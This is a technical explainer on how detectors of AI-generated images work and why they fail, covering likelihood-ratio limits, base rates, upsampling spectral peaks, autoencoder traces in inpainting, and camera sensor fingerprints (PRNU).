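# Why the statistical tells of AI-generated media disappear, and what detection can rely on afterwards

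## What a statistical tell is and how a detector uses one

Detecting AI-generated media means working out whether a file was recorded by a camera or microphone or made by a generator, a model that produces synthetic images, video or audio. Most detectors rely on tells, which are measurable features that occur more or less often in generated media than in real recordings. A tell can be as obscure as a faint periodic pattern in the pixels or as obvious as skin that looks too smooth. Few tells occur only in generated media or only in real recordings. Many real photographs show smooth skin and many generated ones don't, so a detector's accuracy depends on how much a tell's frequency differs between the two. The evidence is most complete for still images.

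At the start of December 2026, pictures that appeared to show Donald Trump kissing a woman on a golf course were spreading on social media. In *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, Novak (2026) reported that ZeroGPT, a detector that ranks high in Google's search results, returned "93% real". A second detector also returned "real", with high confidence. A reader for SynthID, a hidden watermark, then found a mark showing that the pictures came from OpenAI's tools. Novak judged them almost certainly fake, mainly because no reliable source had any other evidence of the scene.

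The two detectors that got it wrong used passive detection, which judges a file from its content alone, in this case the pixels. The SynthID reader had an easier task because it looked for a signal that a generator had put there on purpose. Like that signal, a signed record of a file's origin must exist before the file is checked. When a file has neither an embedded signal nor a signed record, only passive detection is left. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of the field, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) hold that a detector's result may justify a closer look but cannot by itself establish who made an image or whether the event took place.

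A passive detector could have measured only the colour values of the pixels in the golf-course pictures and whatever a program can compute from them. Whether any of that is informative depends on how the generator builds an image.

### How generators make images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other, which *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes as an adversarial game. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and learns to tell them apart, and the generator adjusts until the discriminator fails. Because the discriminator is itself a detector, a finished GAN has already been trained against a detector.

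To train a diffusion model, a program adds noise to real images in small steps until almost only noise is left, and a network learns to predict the noise at each step. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time.

Removing noise from every pixel of a large image takes a lot of computation, so many diffusion models work on a compressed version. An autoencoder does the compression. It is a pair of networks trained together to minimise the difference between an image and its rebuilt copy. The encoder turns the image into a much shorter code, called the latent, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. A latent diffusion model removes noise from the code and then runs the decoder to get pixels, so every image it generates has passed through the same decoder, whatever the image depicts. Not all current models work this way.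 *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2026) tested detectors on two exceptions. PixelDiT, from November 2025, has no autoencoder and works directly on pixels, and Scale-RAE, from January 2026, uses a different kind of autoencoder.

These processes can leave traces that have nothing to do with the image's subject. Many of them are easier to find in the image's Fourier spectrum than in the image itself. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with its own spacing and direction, and the spectrum shows how strong each wave is. Widely spaced waves (low frequencies) carry the broad areas of light and shade, while tightly spaced ones (high frequencies) carry edges, texture and grain. A regular grid too faint for the eye can stand out in the spectrum as a bright point, because the grid covers the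 whole picture but its energy is concentrated at a few spacings. The enlarging steps inside many generators leave bright points like this.

### Two distributions and their overlap

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out the idealised detection problem for text, and the same mathematics applies to images. Cameras produce each possible image with some probability, and these probabilities make up the real distribution. A generator produces the same images with different probabilities, which make up the generated distribution. The natural quantity to compute for a given image is the likelihood ratio, which is the image's probability under the generated distribution divided by its probability under the real one. A likelihood-ratio test flags the image if this ratio exceeds some threshold. This test is the best possible detector, a standard result that *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated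 Text Detection* (2023) proves again for text.

Suppose a detector measures one feature, the amount of fine grain, and sorts images into three bins.

| Fine grain | Real images | Generated images | Likelihood ratio | Improved generator | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| High | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

If real and generated images are equally common, the best rule is to flag an image when the ratio is above 1, which here means flagging the low-grain images. The rule catches 50% of generated images and wrongly flags 20% of real ones. Because it correctly leaves the other 80% of real images unflagged, its accuracy is the average of 50% and 80%, or 65%.

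No other rule based on this feature does better, because total variation distance (TV) limits how well any rule can do. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no overlap. In the example, the event is "low grain", and the difference is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. TV is also half the sum of the absolute differences across the bins: ½ × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3.

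Any yes-or-no detector corresponds to an event, the set of images it flags, so the share of generated images it flags can exceed the share of real images it flags by at most TV. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies the same bound to essays. When real and generated images are equally common, the best possible accuracy is therefore (1 + TV)/2, which gives the 65% above for TV = 0.3.

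Then the generator improves, and the shares of its images in the three bins become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. TV drops to 0.05 and the best possible accuracy to 52.5%, barely better than chance. The old rule now catches 25% of generated images instead of 50%. It still wrongly flags 20% of real ones, because cameras have not changed, so a test on real photographs alone would not reveal the decline.

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* that if this process ends with the generated distribution equal to the real one, no detector can do better than always guessing the more common class.

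Detection may still be possible once a tell fades, because the 52.5% in the example is a ceiling for one feature and an image has many. A second feature with the original proportions, independent of the first, would raise TV from 0.3 to 0.41 and the best accuracy to 70.5%. More images from the same source also help. The number of independent samples needed for reliable detection grows roughly as 1/TV², so a fall in TV from 0.3 to 0.05 multiplies that number by about 36. Reliable detection is therefore still possible with enough images, but that is little help to someone with a single disputed picture.

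Generated images can be easier to detect when they are larger. Aczel and colleagues trained diffusion models on medical scans at three sizes, then trained detectors on the models' output. Most of the detectors did comparatively poorly at 32 by 32 pixels, but all of them were very accurate at 128 by 128, probably because the generator made more errors in the fine detail. In a separate test on 19 collections of small images, detectors did best when the collection was moderately complex. Generators reproduced the simplest collections almost perfectly, and their mistakes in the most varied ones were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

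In practice, nobody knows the two distributions. As Cozzolino and colleagues point out, researchers can only sample the distribution of real images, and a generator usually contains no explicit formula for its own. A working detector is therefore a classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds, and its score approximates the likelihood ratio, though it may do so poorly. Aczel and colleagues gave some detectors raw pixels and others only the strengths of the waves in the Fourier spectrum. Discarding the positions of the waves cannot raise the theoretical ceiling on detection. Yet it improved detection on colour images, though it helped the larger of the two networks only a little. The smaller network had evidently been well below the ceiling when given raw pixels.

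### Error rates, thresholds and AUC

A detector's true positive rate is the share of generated files that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of real files that it wrongly flags. Neither means much without the other, since a detector that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, tested three specialised detectors that flagged few images of either kind. Each wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of the real images. Of the 1,200 synthetic images, one detector caught none, another caught 1.2% and the best caught 9.2%. Human participants caught 65.4%.

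Mistaking authentic media for AI-generated media also does damage. In early 2026, after strikes on a school in Minab, Iran, the country's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts labelled it AI-generated, but later verification confirmed that it was authentic (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*). The accusers may not have used a detector, but one could easily have supported their claim. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), an audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, tested five commercial detectors on 15 authentic photographs related to the same war and counted any score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI-generated". Ten of the 75 verdicts (13.33%) were wrong. Two detectors made no errors, while one, ScamAI, flagged six of the 15 photographs.

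Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an image is flagged. A lower threshold catches more generated images but wrongly flags more real ones. This choice seems to partly explain the NewsGuard figures. Sightengine flagged none of the real photographs but caught only 5 of the 15 that the auditors had altered heavily with AI, while ScamAI caught 12. The threshold can't explain all of the difference, because a third tool, AI or Not, caught all 15 with one false alarm. The ranking is also uncertain because the test used so few images.

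Researchers who want to compare detectors without settling on a threshold use the AUC, short for area under the curve. It is the probability that a detector scores a random generated file above a random real one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the three-bin example the AUC is 0.685 before the generator improves and about 0.54 afterwards. (TV limits the AUC too, by a formula that *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) gives for generated images.)

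The AUC also helps to show what kind of feature a detector uses. In *REALIS*, a collection of 1.43 million real and generated images, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) reduced each image to 12 numbers summarising its content, the objects in it and its visual quality. They estimated the ratio of the densities of real and generated images over these numbers, and kept the images for which it was close to 1, so that the numbers did little to distinguish the two groups. The average AUC of existing detectors fell only from 0.826 to 0.809, so the detectors must have relied mostly on other features. Gushchin and colleagues warn that low-level traces in the pixels may still separate the two groups.

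### Base rates

The probability that a flagged image is generated depends partly on how common generated images are among those the detector examines, so it can be low even when the detector has a high AUC or good error rates. If a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate examines 10,000 images, of which 1% are generated, it flags 90 of the 100 generated images and 495 of the 9,900 real ones. About 15% of the 585 flagged images are therefore generated.

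Cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises that share to about 48%, so even a very good detector is wrong about half the time it flags an image in such a stream. But the base rate may be far higher than 1%. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports an estimate by Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake. "Fake" is a broader category than "generated", but if half the images in the stream were generated, the original detector would be right about 95% of the time when it flagged one. A fact-checker who looks only at pictures that readers have already questioned should therefore trust an alarm much more than a platform that scans every upload, even if both use the same software.

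For the same reason, ZeroGPT's "93% real" can't be read as a 93% chance that a camera took the golf-course pictures. That probability would depend on a base rate, and the percentage alone doesn't show which one the tool assumed, if any. Schnell lists other things a detector's percentage might be: a rescaled model score, a rank within a reference collection, or a figure calibrated on a quite different population. Blachez and colleagues describe an error in the opposite direction. Hive, one of the two tools with no errors on the authentic war photographs, gave a 96.9% probability that a video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a café was AI-generated. Comparison with other footage from the same place confirmed that the video was authentic. Somebody had apparently applied a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background.

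The café video, like many files now, doesn't fit neatly into a scheme with two sources. When NewsGuard's auditors had AI tools touch up the lighting and blur the backgrounds of their 15 photographs, the share that detectors flagged as AI-generated ranged from 27% to 93% depending on the tool. Some of that spread is error, and some is disagreement about what "AI-generated" covers. Jia and colleagues propose calling a file synthetic only relative to a question, when a generative step has materially changed the property the question is about. By that standard, a softened background doesn't make the café video synthetic evidence of whether Netanyahu was alive.

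## Spectral peaks left by upsampling

An image generator has to turn a small set of numbers into a large grid of pixels. The decoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent diffusion model, starts from a grid with one cell for every 8-by-8 block of pixels in the finished picture. A GAN that produces 1,024-by-1,024-pixel faces starts from a short list of random numbers. Both enlarge their grids in steps, a process called upsampling. Each step usually doubles the width and height, so three of every four positions in the new grid start out empty. The network fills them by the same rule everywhere, so if the rule gives the new positions even slightly different values from the old ones, the difference repeats across the whole picture.

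### How a flat row gets a ripple

One common method, transposed convolution, inserts zeros between the existing values and then runs a small filter over the result. In a flat grey area, every pixel in a row has the same value c, so the row becomes c, 0, c, 0 and so on. The filter replaces each value with a weighted sum of its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour, using the weights [a, 1, b]. Each c has zeros on both sides and stays c, while each zero has c on both sides and becomes (a + b)c.

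The row now alternates between c and (a + b)c. If c is 100 and both a and b are 0.4, the flat grey comes out as 100, 80, 100, 80, which is a constant 90 plus a ripple of 10 up and down. The ripple disappears only if a + b = 1. The network learns its weights during training, and the usual training objective has no term that enforces this condition.

A ripple that repeats every two pixels is the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold. Each further doubling of the image's size stretches the ripple, to four pixels, then eight, then sixteen, and these later steps may add new ripples. The ripples appear as bright peaks in the Fourier spectrum. Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Spectral Peaks* that the peaks in generated images typically have periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels in both directions. Upsampling is the usual explanation, though they note that a generator's training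 images may also contribute.

Zero insertion has a more general effect on real pictures, which aren't flat. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (Durall, Keuper and Keuper, 2020) derives this effect from the Fourier transform. The inserted zeros add nothing to the sums that define the transform, so the spectrum of the small row appears twice in the spectrum of the large one, once in its proper place and once as a copy at high frequencies. The ripple in the grey row is the copy of its only component, the constant. In natural photographs, power falls steeply with frequency, roughly as 1/f², so the copy puts strong low-frequency components at high frequencies, where a photograph normally has very little power.

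A filter with a = b = 0.5 fills each gap with the average of its neighbours, which is linear interpolation. It removes the copy of the constant entirely but only weakens the others. A wave that repeats every four samples in the small row becomes a wave with a period of eight pixels, plus a copy with a period of 2⅔ pixels and 17% of its strength. Because it averages, interpolation also produces too little fine detail. Durall and colleagues trained a small autoencoder to shrink images by half and restore them. The restored images had far too much power at high frequencies with transposed convolution and too little with interpolation, and a detector can use either error.

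### Detectors for GAN images

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, asked whether generators built from convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which consist mainly of layers of small filters, share enough flaws for one detector to work on all of them. They trained an ordinary image classifier on 720,000 images, half of them real and half made by ProGAN, a GAN available in 20 versions that each produce one category of picture. They then tested the classifier on images from ProGAN and ten other generators. They scored it by average precision, which measures how consistently it ranks generated images above real ones. Chance is 50% and a perfect score is 100%.

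The plain version of the detector scored 96.3% on StyleGAN, whose structure resembles ProGAN's, but only 72.2% on BigGAN and 67.0% on GauGAN. When Wang and colleagues blurred and JPEG-compressed training images at random, the three scores rose to 98.5%, 88.2% and 98.1%. A version with milder alterations scored 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which came out after they first wrote up the work. But on a model that sharpens low-resolution photographs, the alterations lowered the score from 93.6% to 63.9%, probably because such a model changes only fine detail, which blurring removes.

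The study gives reasons to doubt that spectral peaks explain these results. Averaged spectra showed dots or lines for most of the generators but relatively few for ProGAN, the only one in the training set. The detector still ranked ProGAN images perfectly after blurring and compression, so Wang and colleagues inferred that the traces extend beyond the high frequencies. The "for now" in their title refers to GAN training, which in practice stops before the generator has beaten its discriminator, though they warned that this might change.

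Durall and colleagues reduced each image's spectrum to a curve showing the total power at each frequency, regardless of direction, and gave a simple classifier only that curve. With 2,000 images, the classifier reached 100% accuracy on faces from four GANs that they had trained themselves. On single frames from face-swapped videos, it reached 85%.

They also tried to remove the tell. To the generator's usual training loss they added a spectral penalty:

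L = L_generator + λ · L_spectral

The penalty grows as a generated image's curve moves away from the average curve of 1,000 real images, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In a small autoencoder, even a heavy penalty failed when only one 3 by 3 filter followed the upsampling step, because a filter that small cannot correct such a wide band of frequencies. With the penalty and three layers of 5 by 5 filters, the GANs produced images whose curves were close to the real average.

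Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that JPEG compression also uses. They averaged the spectra of 10,000 images from each of four GANs trained on pictures of dogs, and found that grid patterns were common. Some of these GANs used interpolation, which designers had adopted to remove visible checkerboards. Interpolation did remove them, but the generated images could still be identified by their spectra.

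To test whether upsampling was the cause, Frank and colleagues trained StyleGAN three times on pictures of bedrooms, changing only the upsampling rule. Copying the nearest pixel left the strongest artefacts, and wider smoothing filters left weaker ones. They also used a linear classifier, which can only weight its inputs and add them up, to tell StyleGAN faces from real ones. It reached 75.78% accuracy on raw pixels, but after the cosine transform the two groups were fully linearly separable.

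### A change to the last layer

These results suggested a basic limitation. Durall and colleagues called the effect independent of architecture, and Frank and colleagues called it a structural problem. Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) looked for counterexamples in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*. They reasoned that errors at the final image's highest frequencies should come from the last upsampling step, because the generator's inner layers work on grids too small to hold those frequencies.

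Researchers trained three GANs on 128 by 128 pixel images of faces and changed only the upsampling step. Some versions inserted zeros between pixels, while others copied the nearest pixel or interpolated. The size and number of the filters also varied. All 15 versions that inserted zeros had too much power at the highest frequencies, while 22 of the other 24 followed the spectrum of real photographs. Image quality, by a standard measure, was comparable to that of the original GANs.

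The change also defeated a detector that fits a curve to the decline in power at high frequencies. Dzanic, Shah and Witherden described it in *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019). It had been 99.2% accurate on uncompressed, high-resolution images from five generators. When Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained it on images from each unmodified GAN, it caught between 68% and nearly 100% of the faces from the versions with zero insertion, but under 0.5% of the faces from every version without zero insertion.

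The fix did not work in every case, and they did not claim that it did. In StarGAN, which alters existing photographs, interpolation removed the discrepancy but copying the nearest pixel did not, and the detector still correctly labelled about 52% of the images made by copying. But a few counterexamples are enough to refute a claim that CNNs cannot reproduce the spectrum of real images. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection*, note that another group repeated the test on eight architectures and got the same result.

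The study also casts doubt on how much the spectral penalty achieved. Chandrasegaran and colleagues found that the penalty's published code copied the nearest pixel in the last upsampling step, then applied three layers of 5 by 5 filters. In their tests, the same layout without the penalty matched the curve for real images in two of the three GANs.

Frank and colleagues saw artefacts in GANs that had already dropped zero insertion. This only appears to conflict with the results of Chandrasegaran and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Chandrasegaran and colleagues averaged the power over all directions and compared how it declined in the top quarter of the frequencies. An isolated peak adds little to such an average, so the averaged curve can look normal even when the picture's full spectrum contains a grid of peaks.

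### Peaks in latent diffusion images

Latent diffusion models create image content differently from GANs, but their decoders still upsample. Mandelli and colleagues averaged the spectra of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3 and found strong peaks in all of them, arranged differently for each generator. Fainter peaks appeared when they passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion 3.5's autoencoder without any diffusion, so the decoder alone can evidently produce peaks.

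Under laboratory conditions, the peaks can be enough to identify a generated image. Mandelli and colleagues built a detector that only averages the strength of the spectrum at the points where a pattern repeating every 8 pixels would produce peaks. They set its threshold to give 5% false alarms on a separate set of real images. It caught every image from Flux 1.1 Pro, Leonardo AI and Midjourney, but only 54% of those from SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, and 30% of those from Starry AI. All of these images were uncompressed. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so it leaves a grid with the same period in ordinary photographs. This would probably make the detector useless on most files in circulation.

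Researchers had often assumed that other detectors use the peaks. Mandelli and colleagues removed the peaks from the generated images and ran seven published neural detectors on the results. Two had done poorly even on the untouched images, leaving five to compare. After the peaks with a period of 16 were removed, one of the five caught as many images as before, and three others lost 6%, 9% and 26% of their detections on average.

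The fifth, published by Riccardo Corvi and colleagues in 2023, lost about half. It missed almost all the Flux.1 images that it had previously caught, but none of those from Leonardo AI, so even this detector must have used something besides the peaks. Mandelli and colleagues suggest that most detectors had learned to disregard periodic patterns because they were trained on compressed images. If so, training for robustness can make a detector ignore the most conspicuous trace in the spectrum.

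Fine detail can still help detection. *Beyond Semantic Features* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scrambled the pixel values of images before training so that detectors could rely less on a picture's subject and more on high-frequency traces. This improved results across GANs and diffusion models. Roy and Minu trained networks on the Fourier spectrum alone, without the positions of the waves, and reached about 85% accuracy on images from five generators, including Midjourney 6 and Stable Diffusion 3. They first shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which may have weakened the traces.

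### Fine detail lost in the autoencoder

The autoencoder also leaves a broader trace than the peaks. Its short code has little room for random grain. Suppose that many photographs of the same wall differ only in their grain and that the encoder gives all of them the same code. The decoder, trained to minimise the squared error, does best by returning their average, in which most of the grain cancels out. In general, if x is the photograph and z its code, the variance of x has two parts:

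Var(x) = Var(E[x|z]) + E[Var(x|z)]

The decoder can reproduce variation that the code determines, but it averages away variation that the code leaves undetermined, such as grain. The copy therefore loses power at high frequencies, where grain is strongest. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) prove this for an idealised autoencoder whose code contains none of the noise. Real autoencoders train on a mixture of objectives, but they measured the same loss in those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and Flux.1.

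In inpainting, a user marks part of a photograph and a model generates new content there. A latent diffusion model encodes the whole photograph, changes the marked part of the code and then decodes everything, so pixels far from the edit also change. Nebioglu and colleagues compared the spectrum of the areas outside the edit with that of the original and found a shift. Passing the unedited photograph through the autoencoder reproduced 97% of this shift, and the denoising network added less than 2%.

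*DiffusionPrint* (Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos, 2026) found the same pattern with Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and Flux. Decoding weakened the high frequencies in small patches of real photographs and moved their spectra towards those of generated patches. Patches that were already generated hardly changed when the model inpainted them. This makes the edited region harder to find, because the unedited parts of the photograph now resemble the generated part.

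A detector might flag an inpainted photograph because it detects the new content or because a decoder has processed the whole picture. To find out which, Nebioglu and colleagues restored the original pixels everywhere outside the edit. Their test set had 30,000 photographs, each in an original, an inpainted and a restored version. The median edit covered about 4% of the image.

Most of the detectors that had done well on ordinary inpainting then did little better than guessing. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 55.4% for the 2023 detector by Corvi and colleagues, the one most affected by the removal of peaks. Hive and Sightengine, two of the commercial tools in NewsGuard's audit, fell from 91.4% and 92.6% to about 55%. The detectors were missing edits rather than raising more false alarms. Hive had detected 83% of the ordinary edits and now detected 10%, but it still rarely flagged real photographs.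 B-Free, a detector designed to avoid such biases, held up best, but the share of edits it detected still fell from 97.5% to 64.9%.

Restoring the background creates an unusual mixture of decoded and camera pixels, with a seam between them. This mixture might have confused the detectors, so Nebioglu and colleagues varied its elements separately to check. The table gives the share of images that Corvi and colleagues' detector flagged.

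| Version of the photograph | Generated content | Decoded background | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No | 1% |
| Passed through the autoencoder only | No | Yes | 91% |
| Inpainted, then original content put back inside the edit | No | Yes | 88% |
| Inpainted | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Inpainted, then original background restored | Yes | No | 11% |
| Inpainted by a model that works in pixels | Yes | No | 10% |

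The detector responded almost entirely to the decoded background. It flagged photographs with no invented content nine times in ten and usually missed those with invented content. The images in the last row have no seam from a restored background, yet the result is almost the same as in the row above, so the seam is unlikely to explain the missed edits.

A detector can learn to use the content of an edit, but this is much harder. Nebioglu and colleagues trained the network EfficientNet on ordinary inpainted images, and it reached 95% accuracy on similar images but 57% on the restored versions. Training on restored versions raised accuracy on them only to 67%, and the best of their other networks reached 75%. People also had difficulty in a test with 153 participants, where accuracy on the edited images was 63.8% with a decoded background and 56.2% with the original one.

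Even a casual user can do this, because several widely used editing programs already offer to keep the original background, which makes the result look better. A fully generated picture has no original background to restore, and the decoder's trace covers every pixel.

### Generators that work directly in pixels

If detectors depend on the decoder's trace, they should do worse on generators without an autoencoder. RePaint, the pixel-based inpainting model in the table, fits this prediction, and so do some generators of whole images. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) evaluates a regularly retrained detector on a panel of generators. The detector did worst on the Hourglass Diffusion Transformer, which works directly in pixels, and second worst on DALL·E 2, which also has no autoencoder at the end. Its AUC on DALL·E 2 was still 0.990, compared with at least 0.999 on every latent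 diffusion model in the panel.

Other results in the same evaluation fit this explanation less well. The detector performed well on Imagen 3, whose predecessors worked in pixels, and on two GANs, which have no autoencoder either. DALL·E 2 and the earlier Imagen models are cascades, in which one diffusion model makes a small picture and others enlarge it, so they still use upsampling without an autoencoder. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* suggests that detection depends on the particular upsampler and on how many similar images were in the detector's recent training data. Nobody has yet tested this by adding more images from pixel-based models to the training data.

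Even among latent diffusion models, the trace depends on the decoder. *Déjà VAE* (2026) describes a detector trained only on real photographs and copies of them passed through an autoencoder, with no generated images. On unprocessed images from GenImage, a standard test collection, it matched a detector trained on 162,000 generated images. Its best results, 99.1% to 99.5%, were on three generators that use a Stable Diffusion autoencoder.

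An older method, AEROBLADE, passes an image through an autoencoder and flags it if it changes little. It caught 90% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images when using the model's original autoencoder, but only 33% when using a fine-tuned version of it. Yet the detector in *Déjà VAE* also recognised images from DALL·E 2, which never went through such a decoder, so it must have learned something more general from the copies as well. Part of what it learned may lie at lower frequencies.

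The spectral traces of upsampling have mostly changed with the generator's architecture. *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports vertical stripes in the spectrum of ProGAN and isolated spots in that of Stable Diffusion 1.4, in largely separate frequency bands. Early GANs that used zero insertion had too much power at the highest frequencies, but changing one layer could remove the excess. The autoencoders in latent diffusion models introduced new peaks and the opposite error, too little fine detail. Generators that work in pixels lack the decoder's trace, so detection depends on whatever their own upsampling or other processing leaves behind.

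## The missing noise of a camera sensor

Upsampling and decoding leave traces in generated images that cameras don't produce. A camera sensor leaves its own trace, and the absence of that trace could also be a tell. No factory makes all the pixels of a sensor exactly alike. One pixel might always read half a percent too high and its neighbour slightly too low. These small gain errors are called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). Their pattern stays the same across photographs but differs between sensors, even those in two phones of the same model. A generator has no sensor, so its images should contain no such pattern.

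*Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise* (Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, 2006) showed how to use the pattern to identify the camera that took a photograph, and forensic examiners still use it for that. The method is much less well suited to recognising generated images.

### From photographs to a fingerprint

Kirchner (2022), in *Sensor Fingerprints*, gives the usual model of a recorded image, which applies to each pixel separately:

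I = I₀(1 + K) + θ

I₀ is the brightness that a perfect sensor would record, K is the pixel's gain error and θ stands for all other noise. Because K multiplies the light, it leaves no trace in completely black areas. Overexposed areas show no trace of it either, because every pixel there is at its maximum value.

A pixel with a gain error of 0.5% reads 201 where it should read 200. If the random noise is about 5 units, nobody could find that error in a single photograph. But because θ changes with every exposure while K stays the same, averaging 100 photographs of a blank wall would reduce the random noise to about 0.5 units and leave the error of 1 unit in place.

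Ordinary photographs show scenes instead of blank walls, so an examiner first has to remove the scene. A denoising filter F makes a smooth copy of each image, and the examiner subtracts the copy:

W = I − F(I)

The remainder W is the noise residual. It contains the gain errors, random noise and whatever edges and textures the filter failed to capture. The examiner then combines the residuals from many photographs by the same camera into an estimate of K, the camera's fingerprint:

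K̂ = Σ(W · I) / Σ(I²)

If the residual is roughly K times the brightness plus noise, then plotting a pixel's residual against its brightness in each photograph gives points scattered around a line through the origin. The formula gives the slope of the line that fits best. Suppose a pixel has brightness 50, 100 and 200 in three photographs and residuals of 1, 0 and 1.2. The estimate of K is 290/52,500, or about 0.55%. The brightest photograph counts most because the gain error is largest there.

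Examiners typically need 100 to 200 ordinary photographs to estimate a camera's noise pattern, according to *Camera-based Image Forgery Localization using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018). Kirchner writes that a handful is usually enough if they are evenly lit pictures of a plain surface. Either way, the estimate also picks up regular patterns that many cameras share, such as those from JPEG blocks or colour interpolation. Examiners remove some of these by subtracting the average of each row and column and by filtering out periodic components.

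### The peak and its background

To test a questioned image, the examiner computes its residual and correlates it with K̂ · I, the fingerprint multiplied by the image's brightness. The examiner then shifts one against the other and repeats the calculation at every possible offset. If the camera took the picture, the two agree only when each pixel lines up with its own place on the sensor, so the correlation has one sharp peak. The peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) compares that peak with the background:

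PCE = C(0,0)² / average of C(s)² over all shifts s away from the peak

C(s) is the correlation at shift s. When the fingerprint is absent, the correlation at the aligned position is no different from that at any other shift, so the PCE averages around 1. The usual threshold for a match is 60, which means a peak almost eight times the typical background value. If somebody may have cropped the image, the examiner also searches for the peak at other shifts, which raises the risk of a false match.

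That threshold comes from *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009), which tested over a million Flickr images taken with 6,896 cameras of 150 models. Kirchner reports that at a PCE of 60, the test linked 97.62% of images to the right camera and made about 2.4 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024) notes that PCE does not need a new threshold for each fingerprint, unlike plain correlation, an earlier score.

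The method works because an image has so many pixels. For an uncropped image of N pixels whose residual has a correlation of ρ with the fingerprint, the PCE is roughly N · ρ². In a 12-megapixel photograph, a correlation of only 0.0022 is enough for a PCE of 60. In a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, a common size for finding edited regions, the correlation would have to be about 0.12. Leftover scene content can easily mask the signal in an area this small. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020) regards this as the main weakness of the approach.

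### What a missing match can show

A match supports the claim that one particular camera took the picture. Concluding from the lack of a match that no camera took it would require fingerprints from every camera that might have done so, and nobody has such a collection.

*Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*, by Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, proposes looking for regions that lack the pattern, and assumes that the examiner has the camera or other images from it. Fridrich repeated this condition in an interview with Binghamton University, describing the technique as one more tool for such cases. Shirvani writes that if someone says a picture came from a certain camera and the residual doesn't correlate with that camera's fingerprint, the mismatch is evidence of manipulation.

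A missing match is useful evidence only if the camera that supposedly took the picture is known. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of finding no match if the camera did not take the picture, divided by the probability of finding none if it did. In the Flickr test, 2.38% of genuine images failed to match, as did almost all images from other cameras. The ratio is therefore about 1/0.0238, or 42, which is strong evidence that the claimed camera did not take the picture. If processing has weakened the pattern so much that only half of the genuine images match, the ratio falls to about 2. If nobody knows which camera to test, a comparison with unrelated cameras will almost always find no match, whether the image is real or generated. The ratio is then about 1, so the result doesn't help determine whether the image is synthetic.

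Resizing and compression often weaken the pattern. Suppose a 12-megapixel photograph has a PCE of 300 and an app shrinks it to 2 megapixels before sending it. Even if the correlation stays the same and the examiner realigns the image perfectly, the PCE falls to about 50, below the threshold, because the image has only a sixth of the pixels. Compression also discards high frequencies, which contain part of the pattern. PRNU survives moderate JPEG compression and resizing well, according to Kirchner, but low resolution and strong compression are a concern for social media images.

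AI editing can remove the pattern from a photograph that is otherwise real. Nebioglu and colleagues found that ordinary inpainting destroyed the correlation between the sensor noise in their photographs and the camera's PRNU, because the autoencoder had smoothed the whole picture. Copying the original background back restored the pattern there exactly. Photographs can also lose camera traces when no change of content is intended. *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content* (2024) passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion to get close copies, and programs that identify camera models did much worse on the copies.

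Some detectors don't need a known camera because they examine the general character of the noise. *Effective Synthetic Image Detection via Noise Residual Clustering* (2026) assumes that real images contain sensor noise and generated ones lack it. It extracts a residual from each image with Noiseprint++, a network trained to bring out traces of camera processing and editing, and then compares the image with a collection of real ones. Such a detector can examine a picture of unknown origin, but it relies on an ordinary statistical tell instead of the fixed pattern of one sensor.

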